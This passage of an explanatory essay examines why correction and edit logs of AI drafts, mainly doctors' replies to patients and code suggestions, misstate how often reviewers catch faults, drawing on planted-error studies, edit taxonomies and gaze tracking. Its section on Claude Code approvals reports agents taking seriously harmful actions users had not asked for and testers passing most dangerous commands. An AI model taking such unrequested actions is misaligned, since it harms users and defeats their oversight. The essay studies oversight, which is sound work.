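|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, *s* | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Fault rate, *e* | 2.3% | 11.8% |
| Faulty drafts | 23 | 118 |
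| Faulty drafts corrected | 21 | 24 |
| Sound drafts edited or rejected | 29 | 26 |
| **Corrections in the log** | **50** | **50** |
| Faulty drafts accepted | 2 | 94 |

Team B's patients get 94 faulty replies and Team A's get 2, but a manager who sees only the correction rates can't tell the teams apart, no matter how long the log is.

Comparing two models is easier. If the same reviewers see drafts from both models in random order, and *s* and *f* are the same for both, the difference between the correction rates is (*s* − *f*)(*e*₁ − *e*₂). As long as reviewers are more likely to correct a faulty draft than a sound one, the model with the lower correction rate has the lower fault rate. But the size of the improvement is still unknown, because it depends on *s* − *f*. A drop of one percentage point in *c* would mean a drop of 1.1 points in the fault rate with Team A's reviewers and 5.9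 points with Team B's.

### Where the analogy breaks down

A search engine can show the same page to thousands of people at different ranks. A patient's message usually gets one draft, which one doctor reviews once, so the same draft can't be compared across different circumstances. *Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the extreme case for search, in which every result appears in its own unique circumstances. A model could then rate all results as equally relevant, attribute every difference in clicks to attention, and still fit the log perfectly. A review log comes close to this case if the analyst treats every combination of doctor, hour and place in the queue as different. One of the paper's remedies is to treat similar circumstances as the same, which introduces some error.

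The click model also assumes that relevance doesn't depend on how the search engine presents a result. But a draft can change the reviewer's idea of what the right text is, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Schroeder and colleagues measured GPT-4's labels with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and wrong labels. The same labels scored 0.47 when compared with the majority choices of unaided workers, and 0.79 when compared with those of workers who had seen the model's suggestions.

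Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because workers who saw suggestions were no faster than those who didn't and did about as well on simple comprehension checks. But the labels depended on interpretation, and anchoring may be weaker when a question has a definite answer, such as whether two drugs interact.

Anchoring may also affect replies to patients. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, the replies doctors wrote themselves averaged 34 words, the model's drafts 169, and the doctors' edited versions 160. The edited replies were nearly five times as long as the doctors' own, either because the doctors came to think patients needed the extra text or because they didn't think cutting it was worth the effort.

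Drafts can also affect what people leave out. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) asked 30 beginners to write audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is on the screen. One cooking video showed an on-screen instruction to add baking powder. Of the 16 people who wrote from scratch, 14 included it. The AI drafts left it out, and 5 of the 8 people editing a good draft added it, compared with 1 of the 6 editing a weak one. These numbers are small. The people with the weak draft had many other problems to fix, which may have left them little attention for what was missing.

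Weighting corrections by the chance that the reviewer read the draft can't undo anchoring, because an anchored reviewer has read the draft and judged it by a standard that the draft helped to set. To find out what the reviewer would otherwise have wanted, someone has to answer the message without seeing the draft.

Unlike a click, which either happens or doesn't, an edit also has content. In an example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a doctor kept the first paragraph of a draft and added details about the patient to the second. The equation counts this as one correction, the same as Dr A's reversal of the ibuprofen advice.

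An edited draft can still be wrong, either because the edit missed a fault or because it added one. One participant in Do and colleagues' study added a missing action to a scene from the film *Tangled* but kept the draft's "the woman" for Rapunzel. Another changed "chili sauce" to "ketchup", although the video showed only an unidentified red sauce. So *s* measures how often reviewers change faulty drafts, and they may fix them less often than that.

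Some faults are much easier to see than others. In a draft for an origami video, the instructions were to turn the paper 45 degrees when the video showed a turn of 90, and only 1 of 13 editors corrected the angle. The detection rate is therefore an average that depends on the mix of faults in the drafts.

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious faults and 10% of subtle ones. If an old model produces 50 drafts with obvious faults and 50 with subtle ones, reviewers correct 45 + 5 = 50 of them. If its replacement produces 10 with obvious faults and 90 with subtle ones, they correct 9 + 9 = 18. The detection rate has fallen from 0.5 to 0.18, so comparing correction rates makes the replacement look better, even though it produces just as many faulty drafts and the reviewers are the same.

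### What time, mouse and eye movements reveal

Time is the simplest measure of attention, but people can spend longer on a review without reading more closely. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. The label made reviewers look at a passage for longer, by up to 60% when the code was complex. But their eye jumps stayed the same length, and shorter jumps are a usual sign of more detailed reading. The researchers didn't measure whether the extra time helped people find errors.

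Short reviews can also be accurate. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025), eight trainee radiologists and medical students reported on the same 35 chest X-rays in three ways. They took an average of 88 seconds per X-ray when writing freely, 37 with an empty form and 25 with a form that an AI model had filled in. They agreed with experts most when using the AI's form, scoring 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.58 for free text and 0.60 for the empty form.

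But the AI model alone scored 0.81, so the readers would have scored even higher by accepting all its answers. Most of their improvement may have come from the model, so it doesn't show that they were good at catching its errors.

Mouse movements might be more informative than time alone. Search researchers have long used them as a cheap substitute for eye tracking. *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements* (2021) applies them to searches that end without a click, where the user may have given up or found the answer on the results page.

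*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tried this with chatbots. A website recorded the mouse positions of 59 crowdworkers about ten times a second and estimated from their webcams where they were looking. In 695 comparisons, a worker saw two answers side by side and chose the better one. Models that had only the text predicted the choice correctly about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A model that used reading behaviour was right 64% of the time, partly because people tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and read more of it.

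The true gain may be smaller. The researchers selected the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested the model on, which tends to inflate accuracy. Without that selection, the model was right 61% of the time.

The mouse was more useful than the webcam overall, but mainly for long answers, which people had to scroll. On short answers, the mouse's position was only weakly related to where people were looking. People also read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one, and some workers barely read the answers.

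Chang and colleagues also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. An AI judge scored the results on a ten-point scale. Training on predictions based on mouse data raised the scores by 0.35 points, compared with 0.12 for predictions based on text alone.

Choosing between two answers is a different task from catching an error, so these results don't provide a detection rate. Scrolling data can still show a clinic that some drafts weren't fully read. If a draft is longer than the window and the doctor sends it without scrolling, the doctor can't have read the end. But the ibuprofen draft is only three sentences long, so there would be nothing to scroll. Chang and colleagues warn that companies might track reviewers without their consent.

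### What to record

A clinic can't reconstruct attention afterwards, so the software has to record the relevant details during the review.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Exact draft shown and final text | Shows what the reviewer changed |
| Times of opening, first edit and sending, with idle periods | Helps to separate reading from writing and from breaks |
| Window size and scrolling | Shows which parts the reviewer can't have seen |
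| Place in the queue and time since the session began | Can reveal fatigue |
| Interface version, including highlights, labels and preselected buttons | Keeps a change of design from looking like a change in quality |
| How the software chose the reviewer and the order | Shows which comparisons are fair |

Research tools already collect much of this. Sarti and colleagues logged every keystroke, every removal of highlights and each time a translator entered or left a text box. They left out pauses of more than five minutes. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for programmers that estimates which lines of code someone has looked at and for how long, and saves the text as it appeared at the time. The paper treats these records as estimates of exposure, not of understanding.

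The most valuable addition is some randomness in how drafts are presented. If the software shuffles messages of equal urgency, the drafts at the start and end of a session will be equally good on average, so a difference in their correction rates reflects a change in the reviewers. Because corrections are rare, the clinic would need about 6,700 drafts from each part of the session to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the correction rate from 5% to 4% at the usual 5% significance level.

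Shuffling measures relative attention, as a swap experiment does in search. If needless edits are negligible, a fall in the edit rate from 5% to 4% means the detection rate has dropped by a fifth, which could be from 0.9 to 0.72 or from 0.2 to 0.16. The clinic needs some drafts whose faults it already knows to find out which.

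## What to count, and why reviewers edit

The correction rate treats all edits alike. A clinic could instead measure how much of the text a doctor changed, how long the editing took, or how much of the draft remained later. These measures often give different results, and none of them shows why the doctor made the change.

### Acceptance and survival

Much of the research on these measures involves code completion tools, which suggest the next few lines of a program in grey text. Programmers press a key to accept a suggestion, and the *acceptance rate* is the share of displayed suggestions they accept.

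Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, looked for the measure that best matched how productive programmers felt when using GitHub Copilot, an early AI completion tool. Besides acceptance, they measured *survival* (which they called persistence) by checking whether an accepted suggestion was still unchanged after 30 seconds, two minutes, five minutes and ten minutes. A looser version allowed up to a third of the text to change. They reasoned that someone who accepts a bad suggestion wastes time reading it and then more time deleting it.

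They matched 2,047 survey responses to usage records. Acceptance was the best predictor of how productive users felt, with a correlation of 0.24 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Every measure of how much accepted text survived was a weaker predictor, and these measures were generally weaker over longer periods. The researchers suggest that accepted text eventually becomes part of the program, so users no longer connect later changes with Copilot.

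Even the best measure had a correlation of only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in people's answers. People can also be wrong about their own productivity. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The Copilot result supports using acceptance as a rough sign that people like a tool, but it doesn't show that the code they accept is good.

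Many people also accept a suggestion and then throw it away. Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, tracked what happened to suggestions after users accepted them. The user types a description of a task, and Lightspeed suggests about six lines of code in Ansible, a language for automating the management of computer systems. The table covers 3,910 people who used the tool on more than one day.

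| What happened to the suggestion | Number | Share of all suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and never edited | 24,811 | 40.0% |
| Accepted, then less than half edited | 5,672 | 9.1% |
| Accepted, then given a small edit to a critical part | 306 | 0.5% |
| Accepted, then half or more edited | 2,713 | 4.4% |
| Accepted, then deleted | 7,436 | 12.0% |
| Not accepted | 21,161 | 34.1% |

Users accepted 65.9% of the suggestions. Sahoo and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, *strong acceptance*, which counts only the first two rows and comes to 49.1%. Deleted suggestions account for most of the difference. The researchers couldn't tell why users deleted them, but one of their guesses is that grey text is hard to read, so users accepted suggestions to look at them properly. In that case, the log records an acceptance before the review has started. The Dutch hospital's "start with draft"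 button may have had the same problem.

The stricter measure, strong acceptance, is also sometimes wrong. It counts any change of module as a rejection, because the module is the critical part of an Ansible task and names the action to perform. But in 346 of the 1,710 accepted suggestions where users changed the module, they only shortened its full name, for example from "ansible.builtin.debug" to "debug", which refers to the same module. In another 336, they switched to a module that did much the same job.

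Acceptance rates are also hard to compare between tools. Sahoo and colleagues list rates of 21% to 34% for general-purpose tools at Google, GitHub and Meta, about half of Lightspeed's rate or less. But Lightspeed responds to a description the user has just written, whereas the other tools often have to predict what the programmer is about to type. The Lightspeed figure also excludes users who tried the tool for a day and never came back.

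JetBrains, which makes programming software, now combines several measures. According to de Moor and colleagues, the main one is the *ratio of completed code*, the share of characters in a program that came from accepted suggestions. The company also tracks acceptance and the *cancel rate*, which counts suggestions that users dismissed, for example by pressing Escape. Continuing to type doesn't count as a cancellation, because it is weaker evidence of annoyance.

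A test at JetBrains shows why one measure isn't enough. The company added a filter that hid suggestions users seemed likely to turn down. The acceptance rate rose by between 33% and 48%, depending on the programming language, while the ratio of completed code fell by between 10% and 14%. The test had only 157 to 278 users per language, so the falls could be due to chance. But a filter can cause both changes. Suppose users accept 30 out of 100 suggestions, and a filter then hides 40, including 4 that they would have accepted. They now accept 26 out of 60, so the rate rises from 30% to 43%, even though the model is no better and users get slightly less help from it.

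A clinic could raise its acceptance rate in the same way by drafting replies only to easy messages. It would notice this only if it recorded how many messages got no draft.

Survival is less useful for patient messages than for code, because doctors can't edit a reply once they have sent it. It works better for documents that doctors can still edit, such as visit notes. For messages, the nearest equivalent is a second reply that corrects the first, but doctors send one only if someone notices the error.

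### The size of an edit

*Edit distance* measures how much a reviewer changed. The most common version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another.

Suppose the drafting tool writes this to the patient with the sore knee:

> You should take ibuprofen. For the next week, rest the knee, ice it twice a day, keep it raised and avoid stairs.

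One doctor changes "should take" to "should not take". This adds three letters and a space, so the edit distance is 4. Another doctor doesn't notice the problem with ibuprofen but prefers lists:

> You should take ibuprofen. For the next week:
> 1. Rest the knee.
> 2. Ice it twice a day.
> 3. Keep it raised.
> 4. Avoid stairs.

Each item takes five changes, for the punctuation, line break, number and capital letter, so the edit distance is 20. The draft has 113 characters, so the first doctor's edit amounts to 3.5% of its length and the second's to 17.7%. If the clinic ignored edits below 5% as trivial, it would discard the edit that protected the patient's kidneys and count the one that only changed the layout.

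Counting words instead of characters helps a little. If the software ignores capitals, punctuation and numbering, it counts one word changed in each edit, since the first doctor added "not" and the second deleted "and". But the count still can't show that one edit is much more serious than the other.

Translation researchers have long used the *human-targeted translation edit rate*, or HTER. It is the smallest number of edits needed to turn the machine's translation into the corrected one, divided by the number of words in the corrected one. Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, and so does moving a whole phrase. HTER is a reasonable measure of how much rewriting a translation needed before a particular translator was satisfied.

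HTER doesn't measure the thinking involved. A translator may spend a minute working out what an ambiguous sentence means and then change one word, or none. Someone who rewrites a sentence, dislikes the result and restores the original also gets an HTER of zero, although a keystroke log would record the work. A mistranslation that the translator overlooks gets the same score as a perfect translation. The amount of editing can also depend on the software, as the Italian translators' response to highlighted words suggested.

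Editing time measures some of this hidden effort. The doctor who added "not" may have spent a second typing and a minute checking the patient's record. But the doctor could also have spent that minute on a phone call, and a long edit may only mean that the doctor types slowly. People's impressions can't replace timing. In the pilots that Guo and colleagues reviewed, measured time savings were inconsistent, even though many clinicians felt that the drafts had reduced their burden.

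### Where the text seems to come from

Edit distance can also change when the text is equally good, as Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*. They gave 297 people with a background in computer science three abstracts each to edit, along with excerpts from the corresponding papers. Some participants got the original human-written abstracts, and others got abstracts that GPT-4o had written from the excerpts. In each group, the researchers told only some participants where the text came from.

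Participants received $15 for taking part and, as an incentive to edit well, another $15 if at least two of three reviewers accepted one of their abstracts, chosen at random. The reviewers compared each edited abstract with the published one and didn't know whether the participant had started from a human or an AI text. The editing software recorded every keystroke and blocked copying, so participants couldn't easily pass the work to a chatbot.

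When participants didn't know the source, they edited the human-written abstracts more than the AI-generated ones, partly because they found the AI text more readable. When they knew the source, they edited both by similar amounts, mainly because they made fewer changes to text they knew a person had written. Knowing that a text was AI-generated had little effect. For one human-written abstract, about a method for modelling 3D shapes, the edit distance was 300 for a participant who didn't know a person had written it and 100 for another who did.

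The source of the abstract had no effect on the reviewers' decisions, so the uninformed participants' lighter editing of the AI text wasn't a sign that it led to better abstracts. An organisation that compared AI drafts with human ones by edit distance would have overrated the AI drafts. If it then labelled its drafts by source, the gap in edit distance would shrink without any change in the drafts.

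The effect may be smaller in medicine. Most participants were students working on other people's research, and much of an abstract's quality is a matter of style. A doctor who knows the patient has better reasons for an edit. But doctors also edit for style, and those edits are the most likely to depend on what they believe about the author.

### How much a doctor would change

Seegmiller and colleagues at Dartmouth estimated the amount of editing without an edit log by comparing AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written independently. A language model checked each sentence of the clinician's reply for matching content in the draft.

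This gives two proportions. *Recall* is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains, and *precision* is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a recall of 0.43 and a precision of 0.20, so the clinician would have to delete four fifths of the draft. The researchers combined the two into an overall score of 0.26, which they interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. A much smaller model that they trained themselves scored 0.25.

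When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was also low, at 0.24. Most of the estimated editing would therefore be necessary even if a competent colleague had written the draft. Clinicians agreed more about which kinds of content to include, such as reassurance or questions about symptoms. Their score on that measure was 0.62, and Gemini's was 0.64.

The 26% estimate comes from 100 partly artificial messages, and the comparison between clinicians from 40 of them, which is too little evidence to conclude that Gemini drafts better than a colleague. Dartmouth's researchers collected 146,000 conversations, but they used nearly all of them to train models and tested the drafts on sets of 100 to 300 messages.

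The method probably overstates how much editing doctors would do. It assumes they would turn every draft into the reply they would have written from scratch, but doctors who edited drafts in an earlier study barely shortened them. Doctors may leave in a harmless sentence they would never have written. Like edit distance, the score gives equal weight to additions and deletions, although deleting a paragraph takes much less effort than writing one.

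Changing one sentence in a draft could change a patient's whole treatment. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and had constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. The omission was typical. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, compared with 2% for models without special prompts or training.

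Nobody yet knows how these scores translate into time. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the study, told Dartmouth that editing 75% of a message might take longer than writing it from scratch. He guessed that the drafts would bring a substantial benefit only if doctors needed to edit less than 30% of the text. The team plans to measure the time.

### Why programmers change AI code

The size of an edit doesn't show why someone made it. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, sorted real edits by purpose. They used an extension for a popular code editor that offered suggestions from 20 language models and saved the file whenever the programmer paused for a second. The researchers extracted about 53,600 before-and-after pairs from these files, showing how 1,141 programmers changed 5,831 accepted suggestions over time.

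They defined four types of edit after studying a sample and then had a language model classify the rest:

| Purpose of the edit | Share of edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change what the code does | 56% | Add a function or alter the logic |
| Improve its quality | 14% | Fix a syntax error or add a comment |
| Customise it | 10% | Rename a variable or change the text it prints |
| Remove it | 9% | Delete the suggestion or disable it |

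These types of edit don't separate faulty drafts from sound ones. Someone who changes the logic may be fixing a bug or extending code that already works. Improving quality includes both fixing a syntax error, which repairs a fault, and adding a comment, which usually doesn't. Faults could account for a small share of the edits or for most of them, depending on how many of the functional changes were repairs.

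Programmers mostly either kept a suggestion nearly whole or got rid of it. They abandoned 31% of suggestions within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the suggestion. In 36% of cases, programmers had written less than 5% of the final code themselves. The true share of heavy rewrites may be somewhat higher, because the researchers left out versions that differed too much from the original suggestion.

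Editing fell steeply after the first 15 minutes, so measuring survival at 30 seconds, the shortest of the Copilot intervals, would miss many of the edits. Measuring it at 15 or 20 minutes would catch more of them and include few changes unrelated to the suggestion.

Some programmers also tried to adapt a suggestion before giving up on it. When the first edit customised the suggested code, the next edit removed that code 23% of the time. A log that kept only the first edit, such as a renamed variable, would make these programmers look satisfied with the suggestion.

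Liang and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict the final code from the suggestion and the programmer's first edit. This was difficult even for leading models, which often changed too much and sometimes undid what the programmer had just done. These failures suggest that a single edit may reveal little about what the programmer is trying to achieve.

### Three questions about a clinical edit

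Jeong and colleagues developed a way of sorting edits that is closer to what a clinic needs. They studied the diagnosis and plan section of 30,000 notes, from more than 50 specialties, drafted by a commercial product that listens to medical visits. A language model split the changes to each note into *atomic edits*, the smallest changes that have a single purpose. A doctor who corrects a dose and turns a paragraph into a list has made two atomic edits.

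They classify each edit by asking three questions:

- **Is it clinical?** A clinical edit changes the medical content. It might correct an error, add something missing, cut an unnecessary detail, replace "antibiotics" with "vancomycin", or make a diagnosis sound less certain. Other edits change only the style or layout.
- **Is it grounded?** A clinical edit is grounded if the information given to the model supports it. An *ungrounded edit* relies on something the model never received.
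- **Is it global or personal?** Most clinicians would make a global edit, while a personal one reflects an individual's or a local group's preferences.

The second question separates two kinds of correct edit. Suppose Dr A had added "especially as your stomach ulcer is still healing", because the patient had mentioned the ulcer on the phone and nobody had written it down. The patient needs that warning, so the draft was incomplete. But no model could have written the warning from the message and the record. To prevent such gaps, the clinic would have to give the model more information.

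The estimate that more than 45% of edited notes contain an ungrounded edit is rough. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers then reviewed 20 and judged 80% of the flags correct. Multiplying the two percentages gives 45.6%. With a sample of only 20, the true share of correct flags could plausibly be from 58% to 92%, which would put the result between 33% and 52% of edited notes. The calculation also leaves out any ungrounded edits that the model failed to flag.

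### Training on raw and filtered edits

Ungrounded edits are a problem if a developer trains a model to reproduce the final text. When a patient's record doesn't mention an ulcer but the final text does, the model is trained to add one. It may then learn to add other plausible details that its input doesn't support.

The company's notes are private, so Jeong and colleagues tested this on a partly artificial dataset that others can study. They took 5,821 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a public collection of anonymised records, and had three small language models summarise each stay from the patient's earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then simulated edits to the drafts in two steps. It first changed the medical content to match the summary that a clinician had written at the time, then copied the clinician's style.

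Nurse practitioners checked 25 of these edits and considered all of them reasonable. They judged that 21 matched the clinician's summary, while the other 4 didn't change any medical content. But the simulated editor was more thorough than a busy clinician would be. Drafts by one of the models, Qwen, grew from an average of 107 words to 305.

The researchers then trained each of the three models on three versions of its own edited drafts. The first version kept all the edits. For the second, GPT-5.5 labelled every edit and undid the ungrounded ones. The third left out the personal edits as well.

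With all the edits included, the models' summaries became more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the patients' notes. A score for shared medical terms, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.229 to 0.359 for Gemma, from 0.253 to 0.380 for Qwen and from 0.290 to 0.363 for Llama. Accuracy, on a five-point scale, fell from 2.32 to 2.14 for Gemma, from 3.39 to 1.94 for Qwen and from 2.92 to 1.95 for Llama.

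Undoing the ungrounded edits kept most of the gains and prevented most of the losses. The researchers also undid different shares of these edits for Qwen:

| Training for Qwen | Medical terms shared with the clinician (0 to 1) | Accuracy against the notes (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No training on edits | 0.253 | 3.4 |
| All edits kept | 0.380 | 1.9 |
| 30% of ungrounded edits undone | 0.382 | 2.2 |
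| 50% undone | 0.372 | 2.4 |
| 75% undone | 0.376 | 2.7 |
| All undone | 0.371 | 3.3 |

Undoing more of the ungrounded edits made the summaries more accurate but hardly changed their similarity to clinicians' summaries. Ungrounded edits therefore caused most of the loss in accuracy and contributed little to the gain in similarity. Because accuracy improved gradually, a filter can be useful without finding every ungrounded edit.

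Accuracy also fell when the researchers trained the models directly on the clinicians' original summaries, so the simulated editing isn't the only source of the problem. The cause was probably that those summaries also contained information from outside the notes. The dataset may exaggerate the effect, though, because MIMIC-III lacks some of the records that clinicians had at the time, and a model with a more complete record would have less to invent.

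Nurse practitioners also compared summaries from before and after training for ten hospital stays, without knowing which was which. After training on all the edits, the new summary was less well supported by the notes in eight cases and better supported in two. After training with the ungrounded edits undone, it was better supported in three cases, equally supported in six and less well supported in one. With the personal edits undone as well, it was better supported in five, equally supported in one and less well supported in four. Ten cases are enough to support the large difference between raw and filtered edits, but too few to choose between the two filters.

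Removing personal edits lowered some automatic scores. For Qwen and Llama, it produced the summaries most faithful to the notes, but these resembled the clinicians' summaries less than when only the ungrounded edits were removed. Some of the edits labelled as personal may have been useful corrections.

### How reliable the labels are

That would be unsurprising, because the labels for personal edits were barely better than guesses. The researchers compared GPT-5.5's labels with experts' judgments:

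| Question | Labels that matched the experts | Cases where the experts all agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical or not? | 75% | 84% |
| Grounded or not? | 75% to 80% | About 64% |
| Global or personal? | 52% | 64% |

The 52% is 13 of 25 edits. GPT-5.5 had labelled about half of the sample as global and half as personal, so random guessing would have done about as well. The experts often disagreed on this question too, which suggests that the line between a preference and an improvement is unclear.

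The choice of labelling model also matters. Claude Opus 4.8, used in place of GPT-5.5, agreed with it on whether to undo an edit 82% to 83% of the time with the first filter and 70% to 71% with the second. The Claude-based filter still helped, but Qwen's accuracy recovered only to about 2.9, compared with 3.3. One possible reason is that the simulated edits were easier for GPT-5.5 to label because it had also produced them.

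A clinic that used such labels for measurement would have to allow for their errors. Suppose that 40 of its 200 corrections changed clinical content and 160 changed only style, and that the labelling model is right 75% of the time for both kinds. The model would correctly label 30 of the clinical edits but also label 40 of the stylistic ones as clinical, so the clinic would count 70 clinical edits instead of 40.

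Better labels would fix that count, but they apply only to drafts that someone changed.

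## How often reviewers pass faulty drafts

To measure how often reviewers accept faulty drafts, researchers need to know beforehand which drafts are faulty, so they usually plant errors and count how many get through. The reviewers in five recent experiments were software testers, doctors, teachers, crowdworkers and translators. The testers caught about one in seven dangerous commands, while the crowdworkers caught four in five of the simplest errors.

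### Rare dangers among many prompts

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before running a command or changing a file. The user can only approve or refuse, so a refusal is equivalent to a correction.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how carefully people read approval requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Once in each session, a prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester chose. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

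Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Habit could explain the drop, since someone who has approved fifty harmless commands in a row has little reason to read the next one. But Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous commands appeared at random times. If testers who clicked through prompts quickly tended to see them later, part of the drop would be due to differences between testers rather than session length.

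Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Claude Code's ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, then late in a session they were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one.

Users approve the other 97% of prompts, up from the 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Most commands are probably safe, so even careful users would approve nearly all of them, though Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click without reading. By the correction-rate equation, the same 97% is consistent with very different shares of dangerous commands. If users caught dangerous commands as rarely as the testers did and never refused a safe one, 22% of all commands would have to be dangerous, but there might be none if every refusal was needless.

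Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, a far higher rate than for its commands. So they are willing to say no, and they may well read plans more closely, because plans affect the whole task and come up less often. But they also have more reasons to reject a sound plan, such as thinking of a better one while reading it. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that they catch more of the faults in plans than in commands.

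Anthropic published these figures to justify making "auto mode" the default in its product. In this mode, a classifier, a model that sorts commands into safe and risky, replaces most human approvals. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. A developer with a real database at risk might read commands more carefully.

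Developers still approve some harmful actions in their own projects. Anthropic had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These figures don't measure how often users catch harmful actions, because they cover only flagged sessions and leave out the harmful actions that users refused. People who choose manual approval may also do different kinds of work from those who use auto mode.

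People catch more threats when they expect them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands against the clock. About a third of the commands were threats, and players knew they were supposed to find them. Over more than 40,000 plays, the average player caught about two thirds of the threats, and players missed only 11.7% of the most obviously destructive commands.

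The game also shows why a detection rate means little without the needless-edit rate. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Many of the others who caught every threat had blocked almost every command.

### Drafts that doctors edited but didn't fix

The experiment closest to the clinic's situation is one by Biro and colleagues from 2025, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed AI drafts of replies to 18 fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained a serious error:

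- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition that the patient's symptoms could mean a blood clot and needed urgent attention
- advice about a stomach virus for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed an average of two thirds of the faulty drafts. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four.

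Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited the draft and left the error in. Counting every logged edit as a correction would put the doctors' detection rate between 55% and 65%, but they fixed only about a third of the errors.

The doctors didn't seem to notice the problem. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. That isn't unreasonable, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no serious error, but it shows that reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for a test.

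Biro and colleagues suggest that the good drafts made the doctors less vigilant. That would fit the fall in refusals among Anthropic's testers, but the experiment couldn't test this explanation because every doctor saw the same mix of good and faulty drafts. Every doctor also had a draft for every message, so it's unclear how many of the misses, such as overlooking the blood clot, would have happened without AI.

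The sample is also small. If 7 of 20 doctors catch an error, the true share among similar doctors could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 59%.

### Whether people defer more to AI than to a colleague

A common explanation for such misses is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But people miss errors in each other's work too, so a missed error in an AI draft isn't enough to show this bias. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, isolated the effect of the AI label by showing teachers the same wrong grade and varying its supposed source.

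The researchers recruited 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each saw one student's exercise, a checklist that marked the five parts of the answer as right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. For about half the teachers, four parts were right, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the others, only one part was right, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. They also randomly attributed the suggested grade to either a colleague or an AI system.

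The teachers then gave their own grades. The table shows how far these were, on average, from the fair grade. A teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 points off.

| Suggested grade | From a colleague | From an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 points off | 1.58 points off |
| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 points off | 1.81 points off |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought the grade came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, such as age and subject, the effect was 0.30 points, or 22% of the distance for a colleague's grade. When the grade was too lenient, the difference between the AI and colleague labels could easily be due to chance.

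The teachers showed some automation bias, but it explains only a small part of the remaining error. Even when a harsh grade supposedly came from a colleague, their own grades were still 1.38 points from the fair one, nearly half of the original error. They already knew from the checklist which answers were right. The suggested grade seems to have anchored their judgment whatever its source. Some of the gap may also be disagreement about the fair grade, since a teacher might not think that every part of the answer deserves exactly two points.

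It isn't clear why the label mattered only for harsh grades. Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness made the AI look competent. But the teachers rated the grader's competence only after giving their own grade, and on average they rated the AI as less competent than the colleague even when it graded harshly.

The label had the largest effect on teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or felt confident with technology. The researchers advise caution about these comparisons because some of the groups' margins of error overlap. If the pattern is real, an organisation that picks its keenest users of AI as reviewers may be choosing the people most likely to defer to it.

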